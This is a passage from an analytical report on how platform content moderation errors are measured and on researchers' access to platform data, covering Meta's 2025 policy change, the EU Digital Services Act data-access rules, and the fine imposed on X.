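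Hate speech is harder to track because Meta changed its rule as well as its enforcement. According to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, the content Meta began allowing on 7 January 2025 included comparisons of women to household objects. Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 views were of hate speech under the old rule, and that the new rule permits a quarter of it. Measured prevalence would fall from 20 to 15 even if people saw the same content. If measured prevalence instead stayed at 20, views of content that broke the old rule would have grown by about a third. Meta's statement that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025 therefore doesn't show that users saw the same amount of what the old rule prohibited.

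Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. Meta reports that nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 because it used language models to close gaps in enforcement, and that precision held steady.

The measurement changed at the same time, though. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If a model that removes posts and a model that labels the sample both misclassify the same kind of harmful image as harmless, the image stays up and isn't counted. Measured prevalence then falls even though users see as much harmful content as before. Meta could test for this by having people relabel part of the sample.

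Several things changed in January 2025, including Meta's rules and thresholds and, within two weeks, the US government. A comparison group would help separate their effects. Meta kept hiding bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for reports, so comparing teenagers' and adults' feeds before and after January 2025 could isolate part of the effect of Meta's changes, but only Meta has the data to do this.

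### What outsiders measured

The largest outside study of the change is *Safety Off* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before the change and the six months after. ASIS International (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. Feedbagel's *Study*, a summary of a *WIRED* story, breaks down the figures.

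| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 |

The abusive share of comments to members of Congress rose unless the total number of comments grew at least 3.25-fold, from about 1.9 million to 6.1 million. The total may have grown somewhat because a new president had taken office. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that members of both parties received more threats, so the rise isn't limited to one side's voters.

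The cause of the increase is less clear. In January 2025 Meta also announced that it would show people more political content, which could bring angrier strangers to politicians' pages. CCDH used AI to classify the comments, and classification errors matter less for a comparison over time than for the totals, provided the language of abuse didn't change much. If CCDH collected all the comments at once, moderators and users had more time to delete the older ones, which would exaggerate the increase.

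Meta questioned the conclusions and pointed to its own stable figure for hate speech, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Both measurements can be right, because the extra 54,000 comments are a tiny number on platforms where people publish hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Abuse of politicians could triple without visibly changing prevalence, which is an average over all views and doesn't reflect the experience of the people being threatened.

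A smaller study by the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that fights antisemitism, had a similar result. It examined 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and found a nearly five-fold increase in antisemitic harassment, according to The Jerusalem Post. The comments date from 1 January to 7 April 2025, so the baseline covers only the six days before the change, and unusually little harassment in those days would inflate the ratio.

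Both studies examined politicians, who attract unusual amounts of abuse, so they can't show what happened to ordinary users. The evidence on them comes mostly from a survey of 7,000 users by three advocacy groups, UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* reports that most respondents felt less safe after the change. Particle.news' *Meta Policy Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Hate Speech and User Safety Fears* reports that 92% felt less protected from harmful content and 66% had witnessed hateful content in their feeds.

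The groups surveyed people in the categories that Meta's hate speech rule protects, and those who disliked the change may have been more likely to respond. Without an earlier survey for comparison, the 66% figure can't show an increase. It is still a useful record of how respondents felt, and feeling unsafe can itself stop people from posting.

In a widely quoted forecast from early 2025, CCDH estimated that the change could put 277 million more harmful posts a year on Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. Nobody outside Meta has counted the posts since. Actions against hateful conduct and bullying have fallen by about 27 million a year, a tenth of the forecast. But the forecast covers more than those two rules, and part of the fall reflects content that the hate speech rule no longer bans.

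### Scam advertisements

Missed violations can also cost users money. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the DSA by failing to protect people on Facebook and Instagram from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU saw billions of times. Some use AI-generated or altered footage in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. Users who click usually land on a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details.

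The Commission's case concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk. It says that Meta didn't properly examine tactics that scammers use repeatedly and lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts created to post scam advertisements in bulk. Users who recognised a scam lacked adequate tools to report it. The risk remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk assessments for the two platforms.

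Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, and that it verifies advertisers and uses AI to detect celebrity impersonation.

Those totals don't address the Commission's point, because they leave out the scam advertisements Meta never removed. Meta also reports that it took down 92% of the 159 million before anyone reported them, which means it removed nearly 13 million only after a report. The share of advertising views that went to scam advertisements would be a better measure of the risk to users.

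The January 2025 change probably does not explain why Meta missed these advertisements. Meta kept fraud among the serious violations its software would look for, and the Commission's criticism covers four annual risk assessments, two of them from before the change. Platforms can also check more about an advertisement than about an ordinary post, because somebody has paid for it. The Commission wants Meta to use this by finding out who is behind the advertisements and exchanging warning signs with banks.

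The risk assessments that platforms file each year can't settle the dispute either. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that scams were one of four topics that recur across this year's filings from 12 services. They also noted that the filings don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

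## Why moderation is hard to study from outside

To measure how often a platform's moderation is wrong, researchers would need the posts it removed, the posts it left up, a record of which software made each decision, and agreed judgments about which decisions were correct. Platforms hold nearly all of this information and publish very little of it.

| What a researcher needs | What it is for | Why outsiders lack it |
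|---|---|---|
| The removed post | Judging whether the removal was right | It is offline, and the EU database leaves it out |
| Posts the software checked and left up | Finding missed violations | Platforms don't show which posts the software scored, or how |
| Records of reduced visibility | Counting penalties on posts that stay online | At most, the author gets a notice |
| Model versions and thresholds | Linking an error to a particular system | Platforms rarely announce changes |
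| A sample of posts with agreed labels | Deciding which decisions were mistakes | Outsiders don't have the posts, and moderators' detailed instructions are often secret |

A researcher who has only the removed posts could estimate what share of them broke the rules, but not what share of all rule-breaking posts were removed. Some published totals have a similar gap. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Without knowing how many there were, a researcher cannot calculate what share TikTok labelled.

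Platforms change their moderation models while researchers are studying them. Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark during 2026, so anyone who collected posts Meta removed over that period probably mixed the two models' mistakes and had no way to separate them.

### What researchers do instead

One workaround is to save public posts as they appear and check later which are gone. Chandrasekharan, Gilbert and colleagues did this on Reddit for a 2018 study, collecting 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large communities over ten months. The saved text showed that communities across the site removed racist and misogynistic abuse, while other removals reflected one community's rules.

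Researchers can study removals by collecting posts and checking later which ones have disappeared. This works well on Reddit, where a comment removed by a moderator leaves a different marker from one its author deleted. On many other platforms, a post could be missing because the platform removed it, the author deleted it or the author closed the account. The method also misses everything that software removes before the researcher collects the posts. If a platform deletes 700 posts at upload, 200 in the next hour and 100 later, a researcher who collects posts an hour after publication will see only 100 of the 1,000 removals. Those 100 will include many that the software could not classify with confidence or that users had to report, so they do not represent the other 900 well.

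Moderation of advertising is easier to study, because Facebook keeps a public archive of political advertisements. In 2022 Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues compared 4.2 million political advertisements with 29.6 million others. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more undeclared political advertisements than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the advertisements it flagged as undeclared political ones weren't political. The team could estimate both kinds of error because it could see advertisements that Facebook had acted on and ones it had left alone. No large platform offers an equivalent archive of ordinary posts.

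Test accounts show what a platform leaves up and recommends. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) set up TikTok accounts for invented 13-year-olds in four countries, then paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. One account was shown suicide content within 2.6 minutes. CCDH did not separate harmful videos from those about recovery, so the test can't show how many broke TikTok's rules, and TikTok objected that the accounts did not behave like real users. Investigators can also submit rule-breaking material themselves, as they did when they tested Meta's review with the 22 advertisements abusing Indian Muslims. They withdrew the advertisements before publication, but a test with ordinary posts would expose real people to the abuse.

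Users can also donate their own data. More than 37,000 volunteers installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. In 2021 Mozilla published an analysis of 3,362 reports. Its reviewers judged that, under YouTube's own rules, about 12% of the reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. The volunteers chose what to report, so the 12% is not an error rate for YouTube as a whole.

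Donations could help most with wrongful removals, because the author may still have both the post and the platform's explanation. By the estimate given earlier, TikTok makes about one wrongful automated removal in six months for every 70 users in the EU. If the mistakes were spread evenly, 5,000 randomly chosen donors would supply about 70 of them, enough to see what kinds of post TikTok gets wrong but too few to compare 24 languages. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes donation as still fragmented and mostly limited to past activity, and recommends standardising it and eventually making it continuous.

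Researchers who query commercial moderation services, as Hartmann and colleagues did, control exactly what input the software receives. But Meta and TikTok may use different models and thresholds from those services, and they can also consider who posted something and who reported it.

Interviews with staff can reveal things that datasets don't contain, such as the unpaid suspensions that Kenyan moderators described to AlgorithmWatch. But confidentiality agreements discourage other moderators from talking. Moderators also don't see the posts that software handled without them, so they can't estimate how often the software is wrong.

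### Losing access

Several of these methods became harder in 2023, when Twitter, soon renamed X, ended free research access to its application programming interface (API), which lets software request posts in bulk. Approved academics had been able to retrieve up to ten million tweets a month. X then sold a "Pro" tier for $5,000 a month that was limited to one million, a rate at which the old academic allowance would have cost $50,000 a month.

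In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how much engagement they got. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some advantages, such as view counts for posts, which CrowdTangle didn't show.

But fewer people could use the Content Library than CrowdTangle. When CrowdTangle closed, applicants to the library had to work for an academic or non-profit institution, which shut out most newsrooms, and a data archive at the University of Michigan reviewed their applications. Users could retrieve about 500,000 results a week and had to analyse most of the data inside a controlled online environment, without downloading it. The library also covers only content that is still public, so posts disappear from it when Meta removes them, and researchers can't easily keep their own copies to show what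 was removed.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out that platforms choose which formats, account types and past records to include. Some also require researchers to submit drafts before publication, so a company would learn of critical findings before the public did, even if it never asked for a change.

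### Lawsuits and threats

X sued CCDH in August 2023, after the group reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it "tens of millions of dollars", according to APC. It also accused CCDH of scraping the site (collecting posts with software) in breach of its terms. A US federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish CCDH for what it had published. CCDH still had to defend itself for about eight months, which a smaller group might not be able to afford.

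In 2021, Facebook acted against two research projects that collected data through browser extensions installed by volunteers. It threatened AlgorithmWatch, which was studying Instagram, and disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements. Such data donation therefore carries legal risk even when every donor has agreed.

### The two routes in Article 40

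Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms through two routes. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes how each works.

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
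| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Example | Posts that anyone can see on the platform | Removed posts and records of changes to moderation systems |

Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep data secure, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections. Those who want internal data must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for most large platforms, makes the final decision.

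In principle, researchers can request most of the internal data they would need to study moderation errors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what they can request, such as data on moderation systems, with their changelogs, and archives of moderated content. Platforms must also supply documentation explaining the data, and they can't automatically refuse requests on commercial grounds.

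A platform can ask the regulator to amend a data request if the data doesn't exist. Researchers can't judge whether a removal was wrong if the company has permanently deleted the post, so a study of wrongful removals could go back only as far as platforms keep removed posts.

Researchers must also justify the data they want before they have seen what the platform holds. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), citing work by Botero Arcila and colleagues, warns that researchers may not know enough to make a precise request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, calls the catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial so far".

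Outsiders with access to platforms' internal data could check the DSA database, whose entries often conflict with the platforms' own reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* proposes extracting all the posts a platform moderated in a given period, having AI classify them, and comparing the results with the statements the platform filed. The comparison could reveal missing or mislabelled statements. It would be less effective at finding wrongful removals because the AI might misread the same posts that the platform's software misread, so people would need to label at least a sample.

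### Few requests succeed

Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that 103 of 116 researchers planned to request internal data within a year. They expected to make 602 requests in total, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the application portal opened.

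Weller told the conference on 16 September that regulators had not yet approved any applications. They normally have 80 working days to decide, so even an application filed on 19 May should have had an answer by about 8 September. Regulators can take longer if they give reasons, and they often send applications back with questions, so many of the 49 were probably still open.

Goanta and Iamnitchi describe in detail one refusal to give researchers data. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which would have let them study moderation directly.

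The researchers applied for the data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026. It found they had failed five of the seven conditions, including those on security, on independence from commercial interests and on why they needed the data. They hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

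The researchers accept much of the blame, though they applied before the regulators published guidance. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that a whole university prepares, including its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer, which favours large institutions. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which other researchers need data to win funding and need funding to complete an application for data.

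No one publishes a combined count of requests for public data, but approval rates differ widely between platforms. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk about a project that tracks these requests, reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. The project relies partly on researchers who choose to report their experience, and those with complaints may be more likely to do so. A high approval rate can also overstate the access a platform gives, because researchers have repeatedly found the supplied data incomplete.

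Researchers outside the EU can apply too, if their work concerns risks in the EU. Britain can create its own scheme under a 2025 law but hasn't done so yet. A British expert group proposed one in September 2026, along with legal protection for scraping. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports the group's finding that researchers still face significant barriers. In the United States, senators have reintroduced a bill on platform transparency.

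### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. Of that, €40 million was for failing to give researchers access to public data. The rest was for misleading "blue checkmarks" and a poor archive of advertisements.

Republicans on a US House of Representatives committee published the decision to fine X in January 2026 and called it proof of censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes its contents. For the first five months after the data access rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees worked on requests, all part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its own questions.

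X also turned down researchers based outside the EU and those whose projects weren't exclusively about EU risks. The Commission rejected both grounds. It found that a study of worldwide election interference can qualify if it helps explain risks in the EU, and that researchers don't need to belong to an institution to get public data. It also objected to X charging researchers for access without offering a free alternative.

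The most useful part of the Commission's decision for studying moderation is its finding that X's contractual ban on scraping directly contradicts Article 40(12). Eligible researchers don't need permission in advance, but X can still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove that they qualify. Scraping lets researchers save posts before they disappear and compare what an official API returns with what users see.

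X had until about mid-April 2026 to propose how it would fix researcher access, and the Commission approved its action plan on 15 July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also asking the EU courts to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced it will join the case on X's side, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports. If X wins on the researcher-access point, the Commission's position on scraping will be much weaker, although Article 40 will still apply.

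In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also broken the rule on public data, because burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding doesn't oblige a company to change anything. The Commission's May 2026 list of enforcement results on researcher access included only the fine on X and commitments from the online shop AliExpress.

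Marsh and Seiling note that it is unclear how researchers who don't want to wait for the Commission should challenge a platform's refusal. According to Peers, the EU courts haven't yet settled whether private parties can sue very large platforms for breaking the DSA.

### The platforms' reasons for limiting access

Platforms have good reason to worry about privacy. In 2018 the public learned that an academic's quiz app had passed the data of up to 87 million Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A collection of removed posts could be even more sensitive, since it might include intimate images or false accusations that the people affected wanted taken down.

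The privacy argument is much weaker for public posts. X offered approved researchers the same access as its Pro tier, so anyone with $5,000 a month could buy what X refused to give most applicants. Facebook also cited privacy when it disabled the New York University accounts, pointing to its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC publicly replied that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

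Platforms also argue that researchers might handle data carelessly. That concern is reasonable for internal data, and the Irish regulator has shown that it will refuse a team that can't demonstrate it will keep the data secure. Under the EU procedure, regulators can also require researchers to work in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party, without receiving a copy of the data. This protects the data better than a refusal that drives researchers to scrape it and store it themselves.

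The third argument is that spammers and abusers would use the details of enforcement to evade it. This is plainly right for some details. The source code for PDQ, the image-matching system, is public, and so is its suggested cut-off of 30 bits. Someone who knew that a platform used that cut-off could alter a banned picture until its hash differed from the original's by 32 bits, then upload it knowing that PDQ would not match it. Lists of hashes and current thresholds should therefore stay secret.

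Error rates are much less useful than thresholds to people trying to evade moderation. Knowing that 4% of removals were wrong doesn't help anyone disguise a banned picture. A high error rate in one language might attract abusers to it, but people who post in that language can already see what stays up. Thresholds stop being useful to spammers once a platform replaces the model that used them, so platforms could disclose old ones after a delay.

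Researchers could measure moderation errors without seeing the platform's thresholds. The platform could place random samples of removed posts and of posts left up in a secure environment, where outside reviewers would label them blind and publish only the results.
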